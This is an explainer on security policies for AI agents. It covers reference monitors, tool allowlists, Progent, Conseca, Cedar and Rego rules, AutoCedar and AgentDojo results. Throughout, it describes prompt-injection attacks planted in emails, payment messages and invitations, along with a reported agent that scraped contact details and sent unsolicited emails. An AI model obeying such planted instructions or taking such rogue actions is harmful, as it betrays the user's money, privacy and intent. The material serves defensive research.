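# Tool Allowlists and Information-Flow Rules as Targets for Translating User Requests to AI Agents

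## What it means to turn a request into enforceable limits

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model use software tools to do things for a user, such as moving a meeting, sending an email or paying a bill. The user's request, stated in everyday language, also implies a good deal about what the agent should not do. Since about 2025, security researchers have been translating these implied limits into rules that ordinary software enforces while the agent works. The rules for one request are its task policy, and the formal language they are written in is the target language. Some target languages can only list the tools an agent may use, while others can also restrict the order of its steps or where data may go.

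### The agent loop and the monitor

An agent works in a loop. At each turn, the surrounding program (the harness) gives the model the request and the history so far. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments, for example `send_money(recipient="Ann", amount=40)`. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and starts the next turn, until the model signals that the job is finished. The model chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so the steps are not fixed in advance.

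A language model receives both those results and its instructions as text, so anyone who writes an email, web page or calendar invitation that the agent reads can insert commands of their own. This is called prompt injection. Models have become much better at resisting it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and that in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. That rate is still high for an agent that can reach a bank account. Agents also go wrong without an attacker. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-browsing agent that met a "not found" message, scraped the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. The paper uses the term "rogue actions" for any tool call that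 departs from what the user meant, whatever the cause.

A reference monitor is an old computer security remedy for programs that may misbehave. It stands between a program and the things the program can affect, and checks each operation before it happens. *Tether* (2026) credits the idea to Anderson in 1972. For an agent, the monitor stands between the model and the tools. When the model proposes a call, the monitor checks it against the policy and either allows or refuses it, often giving a reason so that the agent can try something else. *Tether* notes that many commercial systems instead ask a second language model to review each command. That second model has to read the suspect text, which may also fool it. A monitor made of ordinary code doesn't have this weakness, at least while it is limited to checks that code can carry out.

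A monitor that checks tool calls has limits. The arguments of `send_money(recipient, amount)` show what the call will do, but a call to `run_python(source)` could do almost anything, and Tiffany and colleagues concede that checking arbitrary source code takes program analysis well beyond the reach of rules on arguments. A monitor also cannot make an agent finish its work. If an injection persuades the agent to give up, there is no forbidden call for the monitor to refuse.

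### Eight tools and three requests

Take an assistant with the following tools.

| Tool | Effect |
|---|---|
| `list_events(day)` | returns the day's events, each with an identifier |
| `move_event(event, new_time)` | reschedules one event |
| `delete_event(event)` | removes one event |
| `create_event(time, attendee, note)` | adds an event and sends the attendee an invitation with the note |
| `read_file(path)` | returns a file's contents |
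| `send_email(recipient, body)` | sends an email |
| `list_transactions(period)` | returns payments in and out, with names, amounts and payment messages |
| `send_money(recipient, amount)` | makes a bank transfer |

The calendar request, "Move my Thursday meetings to Friday and delete nothing," limits which actions the agent may take. The agent needs `list_events` and `move_event`, but not `delete_event`. An allowlist, meaning a list of permitted tools with all others blocked, fully covers "delete nothing." Moving the meetings correctly also requires an argument rule, which is a condition on the values a tool may receive. This rule can require every new time to fall on the intended Friday. Without it, the agent could move a meeting to a Friday forty years away, which would have much the same effect as deleting it.

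The request "Refund the person who sent me money last week", from Tiffany and colleagues, limits where the agent can get the recipient and the amount. Neither is in the request, so both have to come from the same payment received last week. An attacker can easily insert instructions, since anyone who sends the user one cent can write "please refund to my new account" in the payment message.

The results request is "Email Dr Lee a summary of my lab results and invite Bob to lunch; Bob must not see the results." It limits where data can go. The lab file is a source, a place where data enters the agent's work. The email and the invitation are sinks, places where data leaves it. Every tool the agent needs here is harmless by itself, and Bob is a legitimate attendee, but an agent that includes too much detail or has been hijacked can paste the results into the `note` field of `create_event`.

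### Why one fixed policy fails

Operating systems and phone apps mostly use policies that someone wrote once. This works when a program has one purpose, but a general-purpose assistant's only purpose is to do what the user asks, which is too broad to rule out many actions. The refund request requires `send_money`, but the same call is theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, so a fixed policy must either permit the theft or block the refund. It can't simply forbid `delete_event` either, because tomorrow's request may require it. The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, grants each party only the access its task requires. An agent's task changes with every request, so the minimum access it needs changes too.

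Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, gave an agent on a Linux machine 20 tasks involving files and email, and ran it under four regimes. Averaged over five trials, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, 0.0 with a fixed policy that blocked every change, and 12.0 with policies written for each task. The permissive fixed policy therefore did no worse than the per-task policies on useful work, but it was less secure. When a planted email asked the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address, the per-task policies blocked the forwarding except where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The permissive policy had no rule against it. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 20 tasks made for the study and one planted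 email, and the zero was almost guaranteed because every task required some change. Still, the test shows that a fixed policy can be strict enough to prevent useful work or loose enough to allow harmful actions.

### Who writes the policy, and what the writer may read

Nobody can employ a security expert to draft rules for each request, so a language model, called the policy generator, drafts them. Tiffany and colleagues address the concern that using one unreliable model to restrain another is circular. They give two reasons for thinking the generator is safer than the agent. It performs a single well-defined translation, so it has no long run of steps in which to drift. More importantly, its only inputs are the user's request and the tool documentation, so an attacker can't reach it through emails, web pages or tool results.

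*ClawGuard* (2026) includes the prompt for a generator of this kind. The model receives only the system prompt and the user's task, not anything later in the conversation. It must return a structured list of only the network domains, file paths and tools that the task requires. When it is unclear whether an action is needed, the model should prefer to queue it until the user consents.

Isolation keeps untrusted data out of the writing of the rules, but the monitor can still read that data when it applies them. A rule for the refund request can compare a proposed recipient with the names in the transaction list, even though strangers wrote parts of that list, because an attacker who changes the list still cannot change the rule.

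Isolating the generator has a drawback, which grows as the request leaves more to the data. *Trident* (2026) grades requests by how much they leave open. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" names its action. A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about the weekend buffet specifies the sender and topic but not the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look, and according to *Trident*, no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from an attacker's for requests of this kind. The calendar, refund and results requests all name their actions, so an isolated generator can identify the tools they need, but it cannot determine details found only in the data, such as who paid last week.

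Tsai and Bagdasarian relax the isolation a little by letting the developer mark more context as trusted, such as the user's address book and file names. With the address book, the generator can restrict email to one team's address, when it might otherwise have to allow the whole company's domain. But each added item of context may also let an outsider influence the policy. Even an email address may have been chosen by an outsider, and a long one has room for an instruction.

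### A policy as a set of trajectories

To compare policies written in very different languages, Tiffany and colleagues use the trajectory, which is the sequence of tool calls in a run together with what each call returned. Each policy is then a set of permitted trajectories. If *A* is the set of trajectories that would properly carry out the request and *P* is the set the policy permits, the ideal is *P* = *A*. The monitor wrongly allows trajectories in *P* but outside *A*, and wrongly blocks those in *A* but outside *P*. It applies *P* one step at a time, permitting a call only if adding it to the history so far gives the beginning of some trajectory in *P*.

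Suppose `list_transactions` shows that Ann paid 40 dollars last Tuesday. Then `send_money("Ann", 40)` is a proper refund. If the list had shown only a payment of 25 dollars from Ben, the same call would be a rogue action. A stateless rule, which evaluates each call by itself, must give the same verdict in both cases. A history-based rule, whose verdict depends on earlier calls or their results, can allow the refund and block the rogue action.

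*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that checks a run step by step can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. A run that has broken the policy must remain in violation whatever follows. And every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens.

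Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading a file. A two-state machine enforces this rule. It starts in a "no file read" state, moves to a "file read" state at the first read, and from then on accepts everything except a send. Applied to the results request, the rule would keep the lab results from Bob. But it is far too broad, because it would also stop the email to Dr Lee, since the agent must read the file before it can summarise it.

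"Bob must not see the results" is harder to enforce because whether information has flowed from one place to another depends, as Schneider explains, on what would have happened in other runs. An agent might propose a long lunch when the results are good and a quick coffee when they are bad. The invitation contains no medical word, and inspecting that single run would reveal no leak, yet Bob could learn something from it. A monitor therefore cannot exactly enforce a ban on information flow in this strict sense. It can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees no flow, but that rule will also block some harmless runs. Systems such as FIDES, whose labels travel with data, take this approach.

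### Two ways to get the limit wrong

A policy can fail to enforce the intended limits because the policy language cannot express them. For the refund request, the tightest allowlist that still permits the refund contains `list_transactions` and `send_money`. This allowlist blocks email but lets the agent send any amount to any account. A better policy generator would not fix this, because an allowlist of tools cannot restrict amounts or recipients.

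The generator may also write the wrong limit even when the language can express the right one. The limit may be too loose, as when one policy in *Sapien* misnamed a parameter and so left the real one unrestricted. It may also be too tight, omitting a data-reading tool that the task turns out to need, and then the user loses work instead of money. The monitor does not protect against these errors. *Agenra* (2026) notes that if the policy lacks a requirement, an independent check of the task may expose the gap, "but the monitor cannot enforce the missing rule."

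These errors can be told apart by asking whether a careful expert, writing by hand in the same language, could have produced the tight policy. If so, the fault lies in the translation, and a better model or prompt may fix it. If not, only a different language will. The two fixes may also conflict. A language that can tie a refund to one particular payment gives the generator more chances to make mistakes than a list of tool names does, so choosing a target language means weighing how precise its policies can be against how reliably the generator can write them.

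Some failures belong under neither heading. "Handle my inbox" is vague, so a broad policy may be a faithful translation of it. Failures can also occur after a correct translation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a policy that correctly lets an agent send one approved summary to Alice, and a system that then issues the agent a general credential for sending mail. The policy still limits the content and recipient, but those limits don't reach the mail server.

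### The AgentDojo benchmark

Much of the evidence on these systems comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying the bill in a given file, and a set of injection tasks, such as sending money to an attacker's account, with the attacker's text planted in data the agent will read. Pairing each user task with each injection task in the same setting originally gave 629 security cases. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* lists 14 injection tasks for the workspace instead of the original 6, which brings the total to the 949 that *SecOPD* (2026) and other recent work report. Program code scores each run by checking the final state of the accounts and the agent's answer, because a language model acting as judge might fall for the same injection.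 The scores are utility (the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes) without attacks, utility under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts an average of only 3.49 steps per task and finds that just 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads, which favours defences that fix the plan at the outset. Some cases are also unfair to the agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows one in which the attacker's text overwrites the bill the user wants paid, so no defence could complete the task.

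## Conseca and Progent: lists of permitted tools and arguments

In the simplest target languages, a policy lists the tools an agent may use and sets conditions on each tool's arguments. Conseca and Progent both use policies of this kind, and a language model writes one for each request. Conseca keeps its policy fixed until the task ends, whereas Progent lets a model revise the policy as tool results come in.

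### Conseca

Tsai and Bagdasarian used Conseca to produce the per-task policies for their Linux agent. Its generator, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives the user's request, the tool documentation, example policies, and any context the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, that context included the user's name, the date and time, email addresses and categories, and file and directory names, but not the contents of files or emails.

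For each command, the generator writes three entries: whether the command may run at all, what conditions its arguments must meet, and a rationale in plain English. The conditions are regular expressions, which are patterns that text must match. When the agent proposes a command, a short Python function looks up its entries and tests the arguments against the patterns, without calling a model. If the function rejects the command, the agent receives the rationale, and after ten failures it gives up.

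One example request is "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent." The resulting policy blocks `delete_email`, with the rationale "We are not deleting any emails in this task." It allows `send_email` if the sender matches `alice`, the recipient matches `.*@work\.com` and the subject contains `urgent`. According to the rationale, the recipient must be one of the users in the work email list, but the pattern also accepts `eve@work.com.example.org` because Python's `re.search` looks for a match anywhere in the text. The subject condition is too strict, because it blocks a reply to an urgent email titled "Server down". Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that each rationale fits its constraint. They also suggest replacing regular expressions with a simpler language of prefixes, suffixes and comparisons.

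On average, the agent completed two fewer tasks with Conseca than without a policy. The Conseca paper attributes this to Conseca refusing steps that a task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty summary file with `touch` before writing to it. The basic agent used in the tests could not find another way to proceed. A more capable agent might have, so the choice of agent may explain some of the drop.

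Conseca also checks each action separately, so a rule that allows the first email also allows the thousandth, even if the agent is flooding an inbox. Its rules can't take into account anything the agent discovers during the task. Tsai and Bagdasarian included "When should a policy change?" in the list of open questions at the end of their conference talk.

### The form of a Progent rule

Progent, which later papers use as a baseline, does let the policy change. *Progent* (2025), in its latest version from 2026, defines a policy as a list of rules of this form:

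```
allow | forbid  TOOL  when { CONDITIONS },  fallback ACTION
```

A condition can compare an argument with a fixed value, check whether it appears in a list, match it against a regular expression, or inspect the elements or length of an array. Conditions can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", and a rule applies only when all its conditions hold. Conditions can refer only to constants and the arguments of the current call, so every rule is stateless.

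When the agent proposes a call, the monitor checks the `forbid` rules for that tool, then the `allow` rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome. If no rule applies, the monitor blocks the call. After a refusal, the fallback determines whether the monitor stops the agent, asks the user to decide, or returns a message. By default, it returns a message containing the reason, the user's task, and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

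Suppose the user makes the calendar request, "Move my Thursday meetings to Friday and delete nothing," on Monday 7 December 2026. A suitable policy is:

```
allow  list_events   when { day in ["2026-12-10", "2026-12-11"] }
allow  move_event    when { new_time match "^2026-12-11T" }
forbid delete_event  when { true },
       fallback return "The user asked you to delete nothing."
```

These rules capture the request well. The agent can check both days for clashes and move meetings only to the intended Friday, and it cannot delete anything. The monitor would block `delete_event` even without the `forbid` rule, but the rule's message gives the agent the reason. The policy does not yet restrict which meetings the agent may move, because their identifiers are unknown until `list_events` returns them.

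The generator also needs today's date to work out which Friday the user means. Conseca includes the date in its trusted context. A longer prompt from another version of *Progent* includes an instruction not to assume the current date when a restriction mentions a weekday, so the developer would have to supply the date.

Progent uses generic policies for rules that should hold whatever the user asks, such as an employer's ban on certain data transfers or a developer's block on a dangerous tool. People write these policies by hand, and the policies stay fixed during the task. The monitor checks them first and turns to the task policy only if no generic rule applies. Generic policies can be ranked by priority, so a user's own rules cannot override the employer's.

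*Progent* overstates the resulting guarantee when it claims that the combined policies never allow a call that the generic policy does not allow. A generic policy used alone blocks any tool it does not mention, but when the policies are combined, the task policy may allow that tool. The algorithm does guarantee that explicit bans and permissions in the generic policy always stand. If a generic rule allows `read_file` for every path, no task policy can limit it to one folder.

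### Revising the rules during the task

To write the first policy, Progent gives a model the user's request and the tool definitions, and prompts it to remove irrelevant tools and restrict the arguments of the others. The model writes the policy in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing what structured data may contain. Progent uses this format because models have seen enough JSON in training to write it correctly without further training.

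After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update. It receives the request, the tools and the call, but not the result, so text planted in the result cannot influence the decision. For example, reading a relevant file may justify an update, but sending an email does not. If an update seems necessary, the model also receives the result and drafts a new policy.

An attacker may have influenced that draft, so ordinary code compares it with the current policy. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A draft *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that it allows nothing new. Any other draft is an expansion, even if it loosens only one rule and tightens the rest. Narrowings take effect immediately, while expansions need approval. The user can decide case by case or set automatic answers, which may differ by tool.

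The number of possible calls is far too large to check one by one, so Progent translates the comparison into logic. For each tool, the formula Φ<sub>*P*</sub>(*v*) is true when policy *P* allows a call with arguments *v*, that is, when no `forbid` rule applies and at least one `allow` rule does. The draft is a narrowing if, for every tool and all possible arguments,

Φ<sub>*P*′</sub>(*v*) ⇒ Φ<sub>*P*</sub>(*v*).

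An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied, checks whether the draft allows any call that the current policy blocks.

In the calendar request, suppose `list_events` shows that Thursday has three meetings. The model can then add the condition `event in ["e17", "e18", "e21"]` to the `move_event` rule, which stops the agent from moving any other meeting. The old rule already allowed every call the new one allows, so the solver finds no counterexample and the change takes effect. If text in a malicious invitation caused the model to allow `delete_event` as well, the solver would find a counterexample and Progent would request approval.

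*Progent* calls this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen the limits when tool results contain an attacker's instructions. The solver's check prevents this from happening silently, but whoever approves expansions still has to make the decision. Narrowing the set can also do harm, as the refund request shows.

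### The refund request

For "Refund the person who sent me money last week," the generator knows neither the recipient nor the amount when it writes the first policy. It could leave both open:

```
allow  list_transactions  when { period == "2026-11-30/2026-12-06" }
allow  send_money         when { true }
```

For payments, this is no stricter than a bare allowlist, and leaving out the `send_money` rule would also block the refund. The policy could instead forbid `send_money` with a fallback that asks the user, who can check the name and amount. This works if the user remembers who paid.

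Revision seems to be a better solution, but an attacker might be able to influence it. Suppose the transaction list shows 40 dollars from Ann and one cent from a stranger, who asks in the payment message for refunds to go to account 9931. After reading the list, the model should restrict `send_money` to `recipient == "Ann"` and `amount == 40`, but the stranger's message might lead it to write `recipient == "9931"` instead. Both revisions narrow the open policy, which allowed every recipient, so either would take effect without approval. The malicious one would also block Ann's refund.

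If the first policy had excluded `send_money`, either revision would count as an expansion, and the user could reject the wrong one. Starting with sensitive tools blocked is therefore safer. But Progent's prompt includes an instruction to keep tools that are relevant to the request, and `send_money` clearly is. The longer prompt in the other version of *Progent* includes an instruction to take values only from the "benign content" of a tool result, which relies on the model to recognise the attack.

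The correct revision still copies Ann's name and the amount into a stateless rule, which allows `send_money("Ann", 40)` any number of times. An agent that retries after a timeout could refund Ann twice. In the policy language of Tiffany and colleagues, a rule can instead capture values from an earlier result and require a later call to use them.

### Results on AgentDojo

In its main test, *Progent* used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as both the agent and the policy generator. A short hand-written generic policy allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools and forbade nothing. The model wrote and revised all the other rules. To simulate a careless user, the experimenters automatically approved every expansion of the permissions. Even so, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

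| Policy | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Model writes the first policy, with no revisions | 2.5% |
| Model writes and revises, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Model writes and revises, and a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Rejecting every expansion gave a slightly lower attack success rate than approving them all. The 0% depends on the experimenters' assumption that the reviewer would never allow `send_money` without restricting the recipient and would always reject an attacker's address. A real user may not know which address belongs to an attacker.

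Revising the policy and approving every expansion was safer than not revising it at all, probably because only 6% of the revisions were expansions and the rest tightened the policy. AgentDojo's planted instructions are also aimed at the agent rather than the model that revises the policy. *Progent* therefore tested three attacks aimed at the revising model, again approving every expansion. One was an instruction to allow all tools, and another was a request to permit whatever the attack needed. The third used AgentVigil, a program that automatically searches for effective attacks. All three raised the attack success rate only marginally. However, the two hand-written attacks were requests for broader permissions, and neither was designed to make the model narrow the policy to the wrong recipient.

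The AgentDojo figures do not isolate the model's contribution, because the hand-written rules for reading tools were active too. *Progent* also tested model-written policies alone on the Agent Security Bench, a set of ten agent scenarios, where they reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Hand-written policies reduced it to 0%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. *Progent* argues that a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. The people who wrote the policies by hand had this information, so the gap doesn't show that they were better at translating requests.

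Argument rules also preserved more utility and stopped more attacks on AgentDojo than a defence in which a model only selects tools by name. *Progent* explains that such a defence must either block a tool entirely or allow every use of it.

These percentages are not directly comparable with results on the full benchmark. The experimenters removed two travel attacks that push the agent towards a particular hotel, and they corrected the scores of a Slack attack by hand because AgentDojo counted blocked calls as successes. The benefit is smaller in absolute terms when the agent already resists attacks well. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

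### The results request

The results request is "Email Dr Lee a summary of my lab results and invite Bob to lunch; Bob must not see the results." If the generator knows the file's location and both addresses, it can write:

```
allow  read_file     when { path == "/health/lab_results.txt" }
allow  send_email    when { recipient == "lee@clinic.example" }
allow  create_event  when { attendee == "bob@home.example" }
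```

These rules prevent the agent from emailing the results to Bob or a stranger, and from reading the user's other files. Tsai and Bagdasarian's talk uses a similar example, in which a medical result may go to a doctor but not to a manager. Restricting the recipient is enough there, because the manager receives nothing. But Bob must receive an invitation, and the monitor would allow one with the results pasted into its `note` field, because the tool and the attendee are both permitted.

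A condition on `note` can reduce the risk. Banning words such as "cholesterol" would not stop a paraphrase, and a limit of 40 characters would still leave room for "HbA1c 9.1, diabetic". A fixed text is safer:

```
allow  create_event  when { attendee == "bob@home.example",
                            note == "Lunch?" }
```

Now the agent cannot put the results in the note, but it also cannot mention a restaurant or answer Bob's questions. The time the agent chooses could still give Bob a hint, just as the choice between a long lunch and a quick coffee would. Fixing the time as well would prevent this, but the user would then have to dictate the entire invitation.

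## AutoCedar and Prose2Policy: Cedar and Rego rules written from English

Conseca and Progent use rule formats made for agents. Cedar and Rego are general languages that companies already had for deciding which employees and programs may do what, and they can also control an agent's tool calls. Much of the research on turning English into enforceable rules uses one or the other. A solver can determine whether two Cedar policies permit exactly the same things, so researchers can mark a generated policy right or wrong instead of only counting the attacks it stops.

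### Cedar

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, develops Cedar and has released it as open source. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe it, the language answers one kind of question: may this principal (a user or program) take this action on this resource in this context? The context is a record of further facts, such as the time of day. For an agent, it can hold the arguments of the proposed tool call. Two rules for the calendar request would be:

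```
permit (principal, action == Action::"move_event", resource)
when { context.input.new_time like "2026-12-11T*" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete_event", resource);
```

Cedar allows a call if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. It therefore refuses any call that no rule covers, and the order of the rules makes no difference. This helps a policy generator, because omitting a `permit` rule makes some work for the user but doesn't allow any unwanted calls. Omitting a condition from a `permit` rule, however, can still allow calls that should be refused. The `like` operator supports only the wildcard `*`, and its pattern must match the whole value, so `*@work.com` would reject the address `eve@work.com.example.org`, which Conseca's regular expression accepted.

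A policy's author can check it against a schema before using it. The schema lists the types of users and resources, their attributes, the actions, and the shape of each action's context. The check fails if the generator writes `recepient` for `recipient`, the kind of mistake that left a real parameter unrestricted in one of the *Sapien* policies. Skipping the check is risky because, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar ignores any rule that raises an error while running, even a `forbid` rule meant to block an action.

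The schema also makes exact analysis possible. Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare drafts. The solver always reaches an answer in principle, and it neither misses differences between two policies nor reports false ones. When it finds a difference, it produces a concrete example. In Cutler and colleagues' example of a to-do app, one rule lets everyone create lists and view their own, and another bans interns from creating lists. If someone merges the two into a single rule that excludes interns, the solver returns an intern who can no longer view his own lists. Encoding and solving such a question took 75 milliseconds on average in their tests.

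To keep this analysis possible, Cedar's designers left out general loops and any memory of earlier decisions.

### Where the results request fails

For the results request, in which Dr Lee should get a summary of the lab results and Bob only a lunch invitation, Cedar can set the same limits on the file, the email and the invitation as Progent. The rule for the invitation would be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"create_event", resource)
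when { context.input.attendee == "bob@home.example" };
```

Suppose the agent proposes an invitation to Bob with the note "Lunch at one? My HbA1c came back at 9.1." Cedar allows the call because the `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. The principal, action, resource and context of the current call don't include whether "9.1" came from the lab file, which depends on an earlier call and its result, so the generator cannot write a rule that bars anything from that file. It could ban particular words in `note` or fix its text, with the same drawbacks as in Progent.

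### Rego, with the history as input

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that many cloud systems use to make access decisions. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, Rego was inspired by Datalog, a database query language. A Rego rule holds if some choice of values for its variables makes all its conditions true. The rules apply to any structured data the caller supplies as `input`, and they can search lists in that data.

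Rego has no more memory between decisions than Cedar. But if the harness includes all earlier calls and their results in the input, a rule can search them. This policy handles the payment in the refund request, "Refund the person who sent me money last week":

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.call.tool == "send_money"
    some past in input.history
    past.tool == "list_transactions"
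    past.args.period == "2026-11-30/2026-12-06"
    some payment in past.result
    payment.direction == "in"
    payment.name == input.call.args.recipient
    payment.amount == input.call.args.amount
    not already_refunded
}

already_refunded if {
    some past in input.history
    past.tool == "send_money"
}
```

Together with a rule that permits `list_transactions`, this rule requires the name and the amount to come from the same payment and lets the agent pay only once, which Progent's stateless rules could not do. It accepts any payment, so a stranger who sent one cent could get at most that cent back, but this would use up the single refund and Ann would not get hers.

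Rego helps less with the results request. A rule can permit invitations to Bob only while the call history contains no read of the lab file. The agent can then complete the request by inviting Bob, reading the file and emailing Dr Lee, in that order. If it reads the file first, the monitor blocks even an invitation with the note "Lunch?", because the rule checks the order of the calls and not where the note's words came from. A rule could also search the note for text copied from the file, but a paraphrase would get through.

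Cedar can use history too, if the harness prepares it. Suppose the harness puts last week's incoming payments into the context as a set of records, each holding only a name and an amount. One condition then ties the refund to a single payment:

```
context.received.contains({ name:   context.input.recipient,
                            amount: context.input.amount })
```

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, take this route for an agent that works with medical records. Before each decision, their software computes facts such as whether the current call concerns a different patient from the earlier ones, and a Cedar rule reads the result as true or false. The difficulty for a one-off request is that a developer has to write this preparation in advance. The developer of a hospital agent can foresee that mixing up patients will matter.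 Nobody can foresee every connection between past and present calls that a user's next request will need, whereas a Rego generator could write the search when the request arrives. (Dogwood, covered in the next section, is designed for rules that depend on earlier actions.)

That freedom gives the generator more ways to fail without an error. Open Policy Agent's documentation includes a rule meant to reject software images from outside a trusted registry. Because the rule has `kinds` where it should have `kind`, its condition refers to something that does not exist, and the rule never applies. The output is an empty list, as if nothing were wrong. A schema would catch the typo, but Rego schemas are optional and cover only the parts of the data that the author has described. Another common mistake is to check "any" instead of "all". A rule meant to check that no app is called `bitcoin-miner`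 can be true if just one app has some other name.

Cutler and colleagues also found that Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications, though this hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond.

### AutoCedar: agreeing on the target first

A solver can compare a policy only with something equally formal, so it can't check the policy directly against an English sentence. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model first build a formal target, in pieces small enough for a person or another model to review, and then write the policy.

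The running example is a musician who shares an album through an app. Band members may download any track, and the producer "may also" download any track. No one may download an embargoed track. Fans may stream a track after its release, and everything else is forbidden.

The model first proposes the schema in "schema atoms", each of which declares one type, attribute or action. Mistakes here are hard to undo. If the schema records "band member" as a role that a user has, members of any band can download the album, and no later check will detect the error, because they all use the same vocabulary. In the actual run, the model instead linked each track to an album, each album to a band, and each band to its members.

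Next, the model sorts the sentences into separate ways to gain access and restrictions that apply to every one of those ways. The word "also" makes being the producer a second way to qualify for a download, though the sentence could also be read to mean that only a band member who is the producer may download. The model then translates each sentence into a "condition atom" in Cedar, such as `!resource.underEmbargo`. If it is unclear whether the text lists every permitted case, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.

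Ordinary code combines the approved atoms into floors and ceilings. A floor contains access requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling bounds what it may allow. For one kind of access *q*, such as users downloading tracks, let *L* be everything in the floors and *U* everything within the ceilings. A policy that permits the set *P* is correct on *q* if

*L* ⊆ *P* ∩ *q* ⊆ *U*.

When the text lists every permitted case, *L* and *U* are equal, and the policy must match them exactly. Otherwise, the restrictions alone determine the upper bound *U*.

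The model writes the policy only at this point, and the solver checks it. If the policy fails, the feedback shows whether to tighten it because it exceeds a ceiling or loosen it because it falls short of a floor. The solver usually supplies an example as well. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule by hand, the solver returned a case in which a producer downloads an embargoed track. The target stays fixed, so the model cannot weaken it to make a failing policy pass. After 20 failed attempts, AutoCedar returns no policy.

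To test this repair loop, Vatsa and colleagues built CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks, each with a finished schema and target. Seventy-nine are variations on official Cedar examples, and the other 142 are hand-written and cover cases such as delegation, time windows and emergency access. GPT-5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both solved all 221, in fewer than three attempts on average and for less than five cents per task. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 85 in one attempt from the schema and description alone, 94 with the solver's raw feedback, and all 100 with AutoCedar's directed corrections. These scores measure how well a model can meet a formal target that someone else has written, so they are little evidence of whether it understands English.

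A second test does address that. Vatsa and colleagues generated 200 formal specifications, compiled each into a correct "gold" policy, and had a model restate each specification in English. Given the English and the schema, AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the gold one in 178 cases (89.0%). The same model, GPT-6-Luna, did so in 132 cases (66.0%) when it wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar failed to finish three cases. In the remaining 19, the policy met its target, but the target was wrong. In 17 of those, the target required access that the gold policy refuses, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake.

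The repair loop probably contributed little to this gain. Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining the floors already gives a policy that passes any target AutoCedar has calculated. The improvement must come largely from splitting the English into small claims and checking each one. The English was also more explicit than real documents tend to be, because a model wrote it from a formal specification.

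The third test used real requirements documents, with no schema supplied. Vatsa and colleagues derived 316 access requests from the documents, each with a known answer. They counted how many requests each generated schema could express, and how many of those the policy decided correctly.

| Requirements | Access requests | AutoCedar: expressible, correct | Direct generation: expressible, correct |
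|---|---|---|---|
| IBM course registration | 67 | 58, 58 | 47, 42 |
| CyberChair conference management | 41 | 31, 31 | 17, 16 |
| iTrust health records | 208 | 181, 179 | 189, 51 |
| Total | 316 | 270, 268 | 253, 109 |

Most of the gap comes from the health records, where direct generation produced a schema with generic resources and broad actions. That schema could express more of the access requests but lacked the distinctions needed to decide them. On the other two sets, direct generation correctly decided 58 of the 64 requests its schemas could express. AutoCedar still did better on those sets, mainly because its schemas covered more of the requests.

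AutoCedar's checks cover only actions that the text allows or restricts, which leaves a gap for agents. If the model added a rule permitting `send_email` to the policy for the refund request, every check would pass because email would have no floor or ceiling, even though the extra permission would violate least privilege.

### RAISE: getting it right in one attempt

AutoCedar needs several model calls and a reviewer for each policy. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked how often a model writes a correct Cedar policy on the first try and whether training can improve this. They built a dataset of 5,800 scenarios from 44 domains and held back 375 for testing. They used AutoCedar to write the schemas and targets.

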